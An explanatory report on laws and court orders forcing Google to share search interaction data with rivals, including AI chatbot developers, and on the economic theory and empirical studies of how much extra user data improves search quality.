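# Compelled sharing of behavioural data and competition among AI developers

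## What behavioural data is and how its sharing is compelled

Behavioural data are records of what people do with a service, such as the queries they type, the links they click, how long they stay on a page and what they ask next. The term excludes the content that the service publishes. Ordinary use generates these records, so a company with most of the users also holds most of the records. Lawmakers and judges have begun to force such companies to share their records with competitors.

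The largest cases concern Google. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued binding measures on how Google must share search data under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. The measures aim to give rival search engines data "that only Google Search can collect at scale", according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). In the United States, a federal court ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) set out which data Google must give to approved rivals. AI chatbots that search the web can qualify to receive data under both orders.

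Neither order is settled. Google challenged the European decision in court on 29 September 2026, as Euronews reported in *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). It also asked the judges to suspend the decision, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). The American judgment was also under appeal that autumn.

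### Search logs, clickstreams and conversations

Search engines collect search interaction data, which includes the query, the results shown, their positions on the page, and what the user did with them. Google keeps a log of this data called Glue. According to the district court, it holds the text and language of the query, the user's location and device, the ten links and any maps or answer boxes around them, and the user's clicks, hovers and time on the page.

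A clickstream is the sequence of pages a person visits, which a browser, an extension or a network operator records across sites. A search engine can record a user leaving for another site and perhaps coming back, but a clickstream also shows the pages the user read after leaving and, for example, the shop where they ended up. Firms that gather clickstreams through extensions or paid panels have data only on the people who signed up.

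Chatbot conversations produce different data from searches. Users often click on nothing and instead show that an answer was poor by correcting the chatbot or rephrasing the question in their next message. Google does not dominate this data as it does search. Its estimate for March 2025, which the district court cites, was about 140 million queries a day for its Gemini app and 1.2 billion for OpenAI's ChatGPT.

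A single search session can show how an engine learns from its logs. In *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors* (2026), Damien Desfontaines, a privacy researcher whom the Commission paid to help design its anonymisation rules, analyses one of his own. He typed "grand prix", stayed on the results page for less than two seconds without clicking, and typed "grand prix attack", the name of a chess opening. He opened the first link, from chess.com, and came back after 1.5 seconds, then opened the second, from Reddit, and came back after 37.8 seconds. Then he clicked on a video by Eric Rosen, who makes chess lessons, and did not return.

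Google can infer from this that some people who type "grand prix" want chess rather than Formula 1, so "chess" might be a good autocompletion. The chess.com page seems to have disappointed him despite its branding, while he stayed on the Reddit page long enough to read it. Videos seem to be good results to show for chess openings, and Rosen seems to be a source worth ranking.

All these inferences are guesses from timing. A user may leave a page after 1.5 seconds because it answered the question at a glance, and a session may end on a video because the phone rang. Such cases average out over many sessions, but only for queries that many people type. A long stay can also mean different things. When the results page displays the answer, the user may have nothing to click, and a long stay there is the best available sign of satisfaction.

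Clicks also mean little without a record of what else was on the page. PPC Land, an online marketing trade publication that went through the first 298 pages of the Commission's decision, reports an example using the abbreviation "odm", which can refer to hockey or to original design manufacturers. In it, 70 percent of users click a sponsored hockey link, 10 percent an ordinary hockey link and 20 percent a link about manufacturers. A rival whose copy of the data lacks the sponsored link would conclude that most people want manufacturers, although four in five want hockey.

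### The feedback loop

Search companies use these records to decide which pages to fetch and how often, to work out what an ambiguous query means, and to order the results. This suggests a feedback loop, in which more users produce more data, more data produce better results, and better results attract more users. Google staff described the loop in documents that came out at trial, one of which reads, "With every query, we give a little knowledge, and get a little back".

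The US District Court for the District of Columbia accepted the argument and called the loop a flywheel. It found that users enter nine times more queries on Google than on all rivals combined, and 19 times more on mobile devices. Google's click-ranking system, Navboost, uses 13 months of data, which Bing, Microsoft's search engine, would need more than 17 years to collect. Google also receives a much wider variety of queries. Of 3.7 million different phrases that people searched for on the two engines in one week, 93 percent appeared only on Google and 4.8 percent only on Bing.

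Variety matters because of the long tail, the large number of different queries that are each typed by very few people. According to a Google document from the trial, such queries make up about a third of all searches and 90 percent of distinct ones. Any engine can answer "capital of switzerland", but rare and ambiguous queries are harder. Desfontaines argues that an engine that fails on one query in ten may already be unacceptable to its users.

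The feedback loop is a hypothesis, though, and evidence for one step does not establish the others. Extra data may stop helping beyond some volume. The court thought that point "far from established", yet it recorded that RankEmbed, one of Google's newer ranking models, gives better results than its predecessors after training on a hundredth of their data. Better results may also fail to bring users. The court cited an estimate that access to Google's rare queries would improve Bing's desktop results but shift its market share by only about one percent. Users also arrive for reasons unrelated to quality, and the American case rested on contracts that made Google the default on phones and browsers.

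### What interaction data is not

A search company's interaction data is easy to confuse with its other assets, such as its web index, the database of pages from which the engine picks its results. Google builds its index by crawling trillions of pages and removing spam and duplicates. User records help Google decide which pages to crawl, but the index contains what publishers wrote.

The ranking algorithm is the set of formulas and models that score those pages. Some parts are simple, such as Navboost, which one Google engineer described as a giant table of queries and clicks. Others, such as RankEmbed, are machine-learning models trained on the logs. Both orders require Google to share data but let it keep the models. The data still reveals a little about the algorithm, because a record of which result came first shows what the algorithm chose. Google argued in the American case that rivals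 could use such records to train a model that mimics its rankings. The court found this worry overstated, partly because Google's expert conceded that he had examined whether rivals could improve their systems, not whether they could match Google's. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists systematic replication of Google's results among the forbidden uses.

Syndication means buying another company's search results, query by query, to show to one's own users. Most of Google's challengers rely on it at least in part, according to PPC Land's report on the decision. It gives a newcomer decent answers immediately, but not interaction data, the history of what millions of other people searched for and clicked. A company must build its own index and ranking models before it can use interaction data. Nick Turley, the head of product for ChatGPT, told the American court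 that syndicated results would help "now", while OpenAI built the parts of search that take years.

Language models are trained on published text, mostly web pages but also text that developers license. Authors write this text, unlike behavioural data, which users generate by reading and choosing. A developer can collect published text without owning a search engine, and the public archive Common Crawl already offers billions of documents.

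### A chatbot is a model joined to a search system

The distinction between text and behaviour matters most for chatbots. A chatbot that answers questions about current events combines two systems. One is a general-purpose language model. Developers train it to predict the next word or word fragment in enormous amounts of text, then train it further on smaller collections to teach it skills such as answering questions or writing code. The model has no information about events after its training text ends. In the district court's example, a model trained on text up to October 2024 has no information about Taylor Swift's engagement in 2025. The model is also less reliable on facts that appear rarely in its training text.

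The other system is search, which developers use to fill these gaps through grounding, meaning that they fetch current web pages for the chatbot to base its answer on. The chatbot turns the user's question into a search query and sends it to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of pages. The model then reads passages from them and writes its reply, often with links. Since the model tends to treat these passages as fact, a badly chosen page makes the answer worse. Rare queries also matter here. Turley estimated that slightly more than half of what people want from ChatGPT depends on the long tail.

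If somebody asks a chatbot about the grand prix attack, records like those from Desfontaines's session could help its search system fetch the Reddit thread and the video ahead of the page he left after 1.5 seconds. The records would teach the language model almost nothing about chess, because they contain only queries, addresses and times.

The developers' own choices support the same conclusion. Google considered using click and query data in the initial training of its Gemini models but decided the benefit was not worth the cost, and witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI said their companies did not use such data for this purpose either. The evidence on later stages of training is less clear. Google trains the model that writes the AI summaries above its search results on "Search data", but the plaintiffs never established what that data was or how much it mattered.

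The Commission and the American court differ on how far Google's advantage in search already extends to chatbots. According to PPC Land's summary of its decision, the Commission found that ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's chatbot have innovative language models, but that Google's chatbots are better at finding and retrieving web content because of Google's search data. The American court, using evidence from spring 2025, found that Google's app had no distinct lead in factual accuracy. Both findings can be right, since a lead in retrieval may not show up in a test of the whole product. Neither finding establishes how much a chatbot's quality depends on search records.

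### Legal routes, and two ways to share

Governments compel sharing by three legal routes:

- A standing rule binds companies that a regulator has designated as dominant, whether or not they have broken any law; Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act is the rule behind the EU decision.
- A court can order sharing as a remedy after a company loses an antitrust case, to take away an advantage that the illegal conduct produced, as in the US judgment.
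- Users can have a right to have their own records passed on to a company of their choice, as Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation provides.

The orders against Google require bulk sharing, in which the holder hands over the records of millions of people without asking each of them. A right to pass on one's own records instead allows user-directed sharing, in which a person tells the holder to send their data to a recipient they choose.

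Under user-directed sharing, a rival could receive Desfontaines's entire search history, including the grand prix session, with his name on it, because he asked for that. Under bulk sharing, Google must first remove his identity and break the history into separate queries. The European rules would still keep "grand prix" and "grand prix attack" linked, since the second query contains the first, but would separate them from his other searches. Bulk sharing thus depends on anonymisation, through k-anonymity (each record must share its identifying attributes with at least k people), differential privacy (a mathematical limit on what one person's data can change) or blunter methods. User-directed sharing depends on enough people consenting, which is a serious limit for search. Desfontaines notes that 15 percent of the queries Google sees each day are new, so a few thousand volunteers would reveal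 very little of the long tail of rare queries.

Banking and health provide the longest experience with mandated access. Open banking is user-directed, since a customer authorises an app to read their account. Health data schemes more often work in bulk, letting approved researchers analyse many patients' records without asking each patient. Success in open banking is therefore weak evidence that a bulk search dataset is safe. Health schemes do provide evidence about safety, but the recipients are seldom the holder's commercial rivals.

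Three questions about sharing search and chatbot data need evidence. The first is whether the data helps rivals, who must still build a search engine around it and win over users who are used to Google. The second is whether the data can be shared safely, since the rare queries that rivals most need are also the most likely to identify a person. The third is who gains, since OpenAI qualifies under the same rules as a small search engine, and its chatbot was already handling more than eight times as many queries as Google's in early 2025.

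## Economic theory: when forced sharing helps competition and when it harms investment

Economists have several models of the feedback loop between users, data and quality, and in all of them a firm with more data can keep its lead for a long time. The models differ on whether that lead harms users, and therefore on whether a government should force the leader to share its data. Much of the disagreement comes from assumptions about how long extra data keep improving a product and how firms compete for users.

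### Markets that tip to one firm

Argenton and Prüfer (2012) made an early proposal to require search engines to share their logs. In *Search engine competition with network externalities*, they built a simple model that fits how search engines' market shares had developed since 2003. They found a strong tendency towards tipping, in which one firm ends up with nearly the whole market. They also found that if several engines shared their data on past searches, innovation, search quality and total welfare (the combined gains of users and firms) would be higher.

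Their model was static, so it could not show whether a leader would go on investing once it knew that rivals would receive its logs. Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, addressed this with a model in which two firms take turns to invest over many periods. Users pay nothing, choose a firm partly by its quality, and each bring in a fixed amount of advertising revenue. To raise its quality by an amount x, a firm pays

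γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

where D is the firm's share of users in the previous period, γ measures how hard it is to innovate, and α measures how much user data matter. A firm that served everybody pays only the first term, while a firm with few users pays nearly all of the second term too.

Suppose that γ is 1, α is 0.4, and a firm earns 1 for serving the whole market for one period. Raising quality by half a unit then costs 0.145 for a firm that served 90 percent of users, and 0.305 for a firm that served 10 percent. The leader can therefore afford to invest more, which widens its lead and makes its next investment cheaper. Prüfer and Schottmüller proved that, over a long enough time, one firm takes over the market for almost any initial difference in quality. The proof also covers products that get worse without upkeep, as long as they lose quality slowly enough, which for these values of γ and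 α means less than about 9.5 percent per period.

After a market tips, neither the leader nor its challenger invests much. Graef and Prüfer (2021), in *Governance of data sharing*, explain that the leader can imitate any improvement by the challenger at lower cost. The challenger would pay for the improvement and remain in second place, so investors do not fund it, and the leader can invest less too.

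If both firms have everybody's data, the second term of the cost formula disappears. In the example, both firms pay 0.125, and a small lead no longer produces a larger one. Innovation becomes cheaper and more people can use the firm they prefer, but two firms now spend money on similar improvements, so society does not necessarily gain. Prüfer and Schottmüller's simulations suggest that the benefits outweigh the costs when α is high, meaning that data matter a lot.

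They also found that a leader can carry its advantage into other markets where the same data are useful. Google's search engine, for example, received many queries about places, which helped the company improve Google Maps. The European Commission similarly found that search data give Google's chatbots an advantage in retrieving web pages.

The tipping result depends on the assumption that quality can rise without limit. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that if quality had a ceiling, a smaller firm that keeps some users would eventually catch up.

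### A worked example with diminishing returns

A small example, separate from these models, shows how much the ceiling matters. A leading search engine has 100 million records and its rival has 10 million, all about queries that the leader has also seen. Quality runs from 0 to 100 and follows the formula

quality = 100 × n / (n + h)

where n is the number of records in millions, and h is the number that a firm needs to reach half of the maximum quality. Each extra record adds less than the one before. Returns flatten early if h is small and late if h is large. A regulator then makes the leader give the rival a copy of its records.

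| | Early (h = 1) | In between (h = 10) | Late (h = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's quality | 99 | 91 | 50 |
| Rival's quality before sharing | 91 | 50 | 9 |
| Rival's quality with a full copy | 99 | 91 | 50 |
| Rival's quality with 20 million extra records | 97 | 75 | 23 |
| Points the leader would gain by doubling its data | 0.5 | 4 | 17 |

Prüfer and Schottmüller assume that users divide according to the difference in quality. In this example, the leader gets half of them plus half a percentage point for every point of its quality lead. If returns to data flatten early, the leader has 54 percent of users before sharing and 50 percent afterwards. Sharing does no harm here but achieves little. If a real firm in such a market had 90 percent of users, something other than data would have to explain it, such as its brand or its contracts with phone makers.

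In the other two cases, the leader's share falls from 70 to 50 percent. The rival and its users gain. The leader's quality has not changed, so its own users benefit only if competition makes it improve.

Partial sharing also works better when returns to data flatten early. Twenty million extra records close almost three quarters of the gap in the early case, but only a third in the late case. This matters because regulators usually have to remove some records to protect privacy.

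The last row of the table shows how sharing can reduce the incentive to invest. When returns to data flatten late, the leader could raise its share from 70 to 79 percent by doubling its data and keeping it private. With sharing, the rival would improve equally and the leader's share would stay at 50 percent. Sharing is most attractive in the middle case, where the rival gains 41 points and more data would help the leader little.

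### When firms can pay for users

In the model in Hagiu and Wright (2020), *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, firms set prices and can sell below cost. Each product has a value of its own, plus value from what the firm has learned from past customers, which usually has a ceiling. All customers choose the better offer, so one firm serves the whole market at a time.

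A firm with less data can sell at a loss, learn from the customers it wins, and profit later. Hagiu and Wright proved that the market therefore goes to the firm that would create the most value over time, including the value of what it has yet to learn. A newcomer with more to learn can beat a leader with more data. If the leader wins, the outcome is efficient, so a government has no efficiency reason to intervene.

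Customers can still lose as the leader learns more, because its rival becomes less willing to sell at a loss and the leader can keep more of the value for itself. Sharing data can restore the pressure on the leader, but it can also lead to free-riding, because a rival that expects to receive the data anyway has less reason to compete for customers now.

A simple example based on Hagiu and Wright's formulas illustrates the size of the effects. The leader's data make its product worth €10 a month more to each customer, and the rival would catch up on data after serving the market for one month. Apart from data, the rival's product is worth 80 cents a month more. Both firms value a euro next month at 90 cents today. If the rival won the market for one month, it could charge 80 cents above cost from then on, which is worth €7.20 today, so it is willing to sell at up to €7.20 below cost. The leader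 still wins, but it has to beat that offer every month, which benefits customers.

Now suppose that each month there is a one-in-ten chance that a regulator makes the leader share its data. The rival can wait for sharing, so it is willing to lose only €3.41 per customer. Compared with no policy, customers are €3.79 a month worse off until sharing starts. After that they are €2 a month better off, because the two firms compete on equal data. In today's money, each customer loses about €10. If the rival's product is better by only 30 cents, however, the rival would not have offered large discounts even without the policy, and each customer gains about €26 from sharing.

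Sharing thus hurts customers when the rival's product is strong enough to compete hard without the shared data but not strong enough to win. Total welfare never falls in the model, because the firms gain at least as much as customers lose.

Hagiu and Wright's efficiency result does not fit search well. Search engines charge users nothing, and Hagiu and Wright note that if prices had to be zero, users would compare only the current products and might stay with the wrong firm. A search engine also learns from a user's own history and from everybody else's. Users who leave lose the benefits of their own history, so people want to choose the engine they expect others to choose. Hagiu and Wright think Google probably benefits from this even though users can switch to Bing for free.

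### Data that many firms can use at once

Many companies can use the same location history or medical record at once, unlike a barrel of oil. Economists therefore call data nonrival. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) models a whole economy around this property. In the model, the economy gets more out of data when more firms use them. But firms may hoard their data because they fear creative destruction, in which a newcomer's better product displaces theirs. Society then loses the uses that other firms would have found.

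Jones and Tonetti favour giving consumers property rights over their data. In their model, consumers would weigh the money against their privacy and sell the data to many firms, with a result close to the best possible. The model therefore supports user-directed sharing more directly than bulk sharing, although in search, user-directed sharing would also depend on very many people taking part.

The gains also depend on whether one firm's data are useful to another. In Jones and Tonetti's example, Tesla improves its products with data about Uber's and Waymo's customers as well as its own. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* objects that Tesla's systems may be too different to use those data, and that the model does not hold if each firm learns only from its own customers. This is less of a problem for search engines, which all match queries to web pages, than for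 cars with different sensors.

### Does sharing weaken the incentive to invest?

The objection that sharing discourages investment resembles the usual argument for patents, which is that firms produce less if they have to give away what they produce. For the leader, the objection depends on four premises: the leader has to spend money to obtain the data, it does so because it expects to be the only firm to use them, sharing takes away enough of this reward to make it spend less, and rivals do not invest enough to make up the difference.

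Prüfer and Schottmüller reject the premise that the data cost money, because they treat user data as a free by-product of running the service. The Digitopoly blog post *Sharing user search data* (2015) makes a similar point by dividing a search record into the query, the list of results, the link the user clicked, and whether the click was successful. The user supplies all of these except the list of results, which comes from the search engine.

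This reply is convincing for the records themselves, but a company has to build a good search engine before people will type queries into it. *Antitrust, Regulation, and User Union in the Era of Digital Platforms* (Cong and Mayer, 2023) therefore treats data as a joint product of users' activity and platforms' investments. Sharing could still make the leader spend less on its search engine.

The premise that exclusive use of data pays for this spending is weaker. Each user also brings in advertising revenue, which the leader keeps after sharing its data, so it loses only the extra advantage that the user's records would have given it over rivals. A leader that depends on advertising still has good reasons to keep its users even if others can see what they clicked.

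Prüfer and Schottmüller found that forced sharing does not reduce the leader's incentive to innovate. This result partly reflects their simplifying assumption that the number of users and searches is fixed, which means a monopolist gains nothing from better quality and hardly invests even without sharing. A real search engine might attract more searches per person by improving, and it would then have more investment to lose. The result is most reassuring for a market that has already tipped and whose leader has become complacent.

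Rivals might also make up for a reduction in the leader's investment, since sharing makes their own investment cheaper. The IMF's *Why Data Should Be Shared* (2025) adds that access mandates push data holders to do more with their own data. However, the Technology Policy Institute's *Evidence-Driven Policy Frameworks to Unlock the Power of Data* argues that the larger firm needs fair compensation to keep innovating. Compensation would answer much of this objection, but a high price would keep out the small rivals the policy is meant to help. Google's claim that the European order amounts to expropriation is a legal form of the same dispute.

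Hagiu and Wright's free-riding argument is an objection to sharing based on how it affects the rival that receives the data. It holds only if the rival competes for users partly to get their data, expects to receive the same data without winning those users, and the resulting loss of competition outweighs the later benefits. In the worked example with h = 10, collecting ten million extra records would raise the rival's quality from 50 to 67, but those records would add nothing once the rival had a copy of the leader's.

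Graef and Prüfer reply that this harm cannot arise when users already pay nothing, but a search engine can also compete by improving its product or by paying phone makers to install it as the default, and it could cut back on both. A rival still has reasons to compete, because it needs users to earn advertising revenue and a working search engine to benefit from the data. Free-riding is therefore likely to be worst during the wait for an expected order.

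### The 1956 Bell decree

An American antitrust case provides evidence about an actual order to share. Bell, the telephone monopoly, was accused of shutting competitors out of the market for telecommunications equipment. In 1956 it agreed to a consent decree, a settlement with the force of a court order, that required it to license all its existing patents without royalties, including those for inventions unrelated to telephones.

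*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compares later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other firms. The decree led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. The 2017 working paper by Watzinger and colleagues estimates that follow-on innovation rose by 17 percent, mainly because of young and small companies.

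The Bell evidence supports sharing more as a way to spread knowledge than as a way to restore competition with the dominant firm. Innovation did not increase in telephone equipment, the market that had led to the case. This was probably because Bell still made the equipment and ran the network that needed it, so an outsider with a free licence had trouble finding a buyer. Rivals of Google might face a similar obstacle if they get the data but cannot reach users.

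Patents also differ from search data in ways that limit the comparison. The decree covered existing patents, so it came too late to discourage the research behind them. A continuing duty to share search data also covers future records, which could weaken the leader's incentive to invest. On the other hand, Bell had to pay researchers to make its inventions, whereas users create most of a search record for free.

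Patents and search records also differ in how recipients use them. A patent describes an invention so that an engineer can build it, and a licence gives legal permission to do so. Search records are secret until the holder shares them, are useful only in large numbers, and need constant renewal as people's interests and the web change. A firm that received Bell's licences could develop the inventions on its own for years, whereas a search engine using Google's records would continue to depend on Google's cooperation.

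### What the models cannot settle

Prüfer and Schottmüller, like Hagiu and Wright, model competition between two firms, while a real order may serve many recipients of very different sizes. Hagiu and Wright conclude that sharing benefits consumers mainly when the recipient is far behind. Graef and Prüfer would require only firms with at least 30 percent of the market to share, but this threshold does not address how large the recipients may be.

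The models also largely leave out how well a rival can use the data. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, both firms have the same costs once they share data, and the result of my worked example of two search engines would change if the rival had worse engineers.

 

*Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026), a critique by the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, lists ranking architecture, engineering capacity, distribution and brand among the factors besides data that determine how well a rival does. A rival's success or failure after receiving the data therefore does not prove whether the data were useful.

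Above all, theory cannot determine how fast the returns to data diminish. Prüfer and Schottmüller set no upper limit on quality, while Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Data-enabled learning*, argue that in many industries the benefits run out after relatively few customers. They give the example of speech recognition, where better algorithms and public datasets have removed most of the value of a firm's own customer data. In their 2020 paper they also consider an S-shaped curve, on which data are worth little below some minimum amount. A rival that received too few records would then gain little from them.

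The returns to more data may differ between queries on the same search engine. A few thousand clicks may be enough to identify the best answer to "capital of switzerland", while an engine may see a rare query only once or twice a year, so the next click could still improve its results a lot. Returns could then flatten early for most searches and late for rare ones, and the value of sharing would depend on how many rare queries the shared data contain.

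## Studies of how much extra user data improves search

Measurements on several search engines support the idea that the benefit of extra data levels off sooner for common queries than for rare ones. Researchers agree less about how far a rival with Google's data could catch up, and whether users would switch to it if it did. Most of them judge quality by the click-through rate, the percentage of searches in which the user clicks on a result. Their exact definitions vary, and the rates they report range from under 25 to over 70 percent, so it is safer to compare the changes they found than the rates themselves.

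### One engine with different amounts of data

The cleanest test is to change only the data a search engine uses. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) did this with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich with its own web index. Cliqz also offered a browser and a Firefox extension, which anonymously recorded people's searches on any engine and the results they chose. Cliqz could therefore already learn from some clicks on Google's results, much as a company receiving shared data would.

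In April 2020, the researchers sorted one week of queries into five groups by popularity. Cliqz then answered the same queries with all its click records, with 90 percent of them, and so on down to 0.1 percent. To simulate having less data, it reduced the number of clicks on each page for each query proportionally and rounded down, so ten clicks became five with half the data, one with a tenth and none with a hundredth.

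For 493 of the queries, 565 raters scored the top five results from 1 (as bad as no results) to 7 (completely satisfied). They also scored Google's and Bing's results, without knowing which engine had produced which list. The table gives the average scores with full data and how many points Cliqz lost with less data. The losses come from a regression that adjusts for strict and lenient raters, in the supplement to *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?* (2025).

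| Queries | Share of searches | Google's score | Cliqz's score | Cliqz's loss with half its data | With a fifth | With a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 11% | 6.32 | 6.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Popular | 6% | 6.17 | 5.97 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| Less popular | 10% | 6.16 | 5.94 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 3.14 |
| Rare | 18% | 5.77 | 4.99 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 2.78 |
| Rarest | 56% | 5.70 | 4.70 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 2.79 |

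Cliqz scored within about 0.2 points of Google on the three more popular groups of queries but one point behind on the rarest group. People type each of these rare queries only about once a week, but together they make up most searches. When the groups are weighted by their share of searches, the two rarest account for more than 90% of the gap.

Klein and colleagues conclude that for popular queries the returns from more data level off at about a fifth of Cliqz's data, while for rare queries they were still rising when Cliqz used everything it had. This describes the most popular queries well but the "less popular" group less well, since that group lost almost as much as the "rare" group when Cliqz kept only a fifth of its data. The contrast is clearest between half the data and all of it, where the extra data added 0.31 points on the rarest queries and almost nothing on the popular ones.

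Part of the loss came from queries for which Cliqz found nothing. It returned an empty page for 3 percent of queries with all its data, 13 percent with a tenth of the data and half with a hundredth, and the researchers gave every empty page the lowest score. Among the 243 queries for which Cliqz always found something, the gap with Google on the rarest queries was 0.49 points instead of 1.00. Click records thus helped Cliqz find pages as well as rank them, and an engine with a better index might depend on them less.

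The estimated losses may be too low or too high. Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller datasets, and scaling every count by the same factor leaves out the random noise of a small sample. Klein and colleagues therefore regard their estimates as conservative. But rounding down the scaled counts has the opposite effect. At half the data, it removed every page that people had clicked only once for a given query, whereas a random half of the records would have kept about half of those clicks. This probably exaggerates the losses most for rare queries, because many of their pages have only one click.

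The experiment also could not show what Cliqz would have done with more data. Cliqz announced its closure two days after the test, and Klein and colleagues leave open whether it could have matched Google. Klein and colleagues call data sharing a necessary condition for competition in search, though probably not a sufficient one. Their evidence does not establish that it is necessary, because they did not test whether a better algorithm or a larger index could have the same effect. Jens Prüfer, a co-author, had also argued for sharing in his earlier theoretical work.

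### Following new queries as they become popular

Data from larger engines can show what happens at higher search volumes, but researchers cannot choose how many searches each query receives. Popular queries have higher click-through rates partly because they are easier. Someone who types "facebook.com" wants one particular page, and any engine can find it.

One way round this problem is to follow queries that start out rare and become popular. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) did this with browser logs of more than 500 billion searches on two large engines. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft. They picked about 18,000 queries that had fewer than 200 clicks in the first three months and between 1,000 and 2,000 over the year. On both engines, the click-through rate rose by about two percentage points per 1,000 clicks, with a margin of error running from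 one to three points. About 98 percent of the clicks went to pages the engine already had, so the improvement did not come from newly published pages.

A difference of two or three percentage points may matter even when the click-through rate on rare queries is around 70 percent. In a hypothetical comparison by He and colleagues, a newcomer could reach 60 percent without any past user data. Engines would then really compete only over the remaining 10 points, and two or three points would be 20 to 30 percent of that range.

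Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used Bing's logs to follow 43,991 queries that Bing had not recorded in the previous year. The people who type a query change over time, which can change the click-through rate even when the results stay the same. On the day of a news event, for example, users may click to read about it, while those who search a month later may only want to check the date. The researchers therefore counted only the changes in click-through rate that came from changes in the results. They estimated how often people clicked when a particular page was at the top, then measured whether Bing moved better pages to the top as searches accumulated.

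The curve that fitted their data is

click-through rate = a + 0.0056 × (n^0.054 − 1) / 0.054

where n is the number of past searches for the query and a is its starting rate. This is close to a logarithm. Each doubling of the data adds about half a percentage point, whether from 10 searches to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Returns keep diminishing, but there is no point at which they stop.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's average click-through rate from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. Microsoft supplied the logs and would have benefited from a larger estimate, which makes this small one more credible.

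On such a curve, the gain depends on how many times more data the leader has. The estimate of 1.3 points assumes a ratio of about four to one. The US court compared 17 years of Bing's click data with 13 months of Google's, which implies a ratio of about sixteen to one. At that ratio, the same formula puts Bing's rate at about 26 percent, a gain of 2.5 points. A much smaller engine that had seen a query 10 times, when Google had seen it 1,000 times, would gain 3.3 points on that query. These are extrapolations, since few new queries become very popular and established queries may behave differently. They also assume that the extra records are as useful as those the engine collects itself.

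The studies of logs agree fairly well on the effect of more searches for the same query. He and colleagues found a gain of about two points between 300 and 1,900 searches, compared with 1.5 from the formula based on Bing's logs. In *Complementarities in learning from data*, Schäfer and Sapi (2023) used Yahoo data and found a gain of three to five points between the first search and the 5,000th, compared with 6.1 from the Bing formula.

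### How rare is a rare query?

Estimates of how many searches are rare differ much more. The share is 74 percent in the Cliqz data and about a third in the Google document from the US trial. In Bing's logs, 39 percent of searches were for queries typed fewer than 100 times in a year. Klein and colleagues counted one week of searches by users of one browser and one extension, so many queries that look rare in their data would be routine for Google. The 74 percent figure applies to a small engine, which has the most to gain from sharing, but it overstates how many queries are hard for a large one.

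An engine can also learn about a rare query from similar ones. Di He and colleagues grouped queries whose users had clicked on the same pages, and found that 1.1 billion different queries expressed only about 118 million intentions. When somebody typed "Pasadena Ethiopian Restaurant" for what they believed was the first time, both engines already gave excellent results, because earlier users had searched for each part of the phrase. Searches for related queries predicted an improvement in results about as well as searches for the query itself. Even with records from related queries included, about one query in ten had fewer than 1,000 relevant records.

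Learning across queries could make scale less important, because a rare query is seldom completely new, or more important, because an engine needs many clicks to discover which queries are related. He and colleagues found that limiting the data greatly reduced the number of connections between queries. Allcott and colleagues found less learning across queries at Bing. A search for a very similar query was worth about 40 percent as much as a search for the original, but few queries had such a close match. Including this effect raised Bing's gain from Google's data only from 1.3 to 1.5 points.

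### Records per query and records per person

Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, found no benefit from keeping data longer. They studied three policy changes. Yahoo cut the time it kept identifiable search logs from 13 months to three in December 2008, Bing cut its own from 18 months to six in January 2010, and Yahoo raised its limit to 18 months in April 2011. They used British browsing data to measure how often people left one search engine for another search page, which suggests that the first engine had not given people what they wanted. None of the changes had a statistically significant effect on this measure compared with engines that had kept their policies.

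The two-month comparison for Bing is fairly precise and is consistent with a rise in repeat searches of at most about 3 percent, but the data on Yahoo's cut would also fit a rise of about 25 percent. Repeat searches are also a crude measure, because someone who settles for a mediocre page does not search again. Chiou and Tucker add that Google, the market leader, did not change its policy, and that they could not observe long-term effects.

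A more important difference from the other studies is that the policies mainly made old records anonymous. Microsoft, for example, deleted the internet address attached to each query after six months. Bing could no longer easily link old searches made from the same computer, but it may still have had the queries and clicks. Chiou and Tucker therefore tested the value of old records about individuals more than the value of having many clicks for each query.

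Records about individuals can still matter when they are recent. Schäfer and Sapi found that Yahoo learned faster from its users as a whole when it had more data on each of them. The grand prix session shows one way this can happen, since the second query made clear what the first meant. When Yahoo extended its retention period in 2011, it said it needed more data on user behaviour for personalised services, though it was defending its own policy.

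Because the European rules separate a person's unrelated searches, a rival would get many records per query but few per person. If the two kinds of data reinforce each other, as Schäfer and Sapi argue, those records would help the rival less than they help Google. In that case, Allcott and colleagues' estimate is too high for an anonymised copy, because it is for a case where Bing uses Google's records as if it had collected them.

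### When a better method replaces data

Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed during the experiment, but a real company can adjust when it loses data. Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, worked with a small Chinese search engine that used the market leader's autocomplete service for its own search suggestions. They randomly assigned more than 2.3 million users to see suggestions with or without this source. Klein and colleagues, citing a 2024 version of the study, report that losing the source cut the click-through rate on suggestions by 4.6 percent, even though the engine's algorithm could adjust. The experiment covered only suggestions, and the engine received the leader's finished output, which is more like syndication than getting a copy of its search logs.

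Language-model methods may change the returns to data more. An engine that relies on counts of past clicks can do little with a phrase nobody has typed before. He and colleagues' method could connect two queries only after users had clicked on the same pages for both. A model trained on ordinary text can recognise that two phrases have similar meanings without any clicks, and can apply what it has learned about one to the other.

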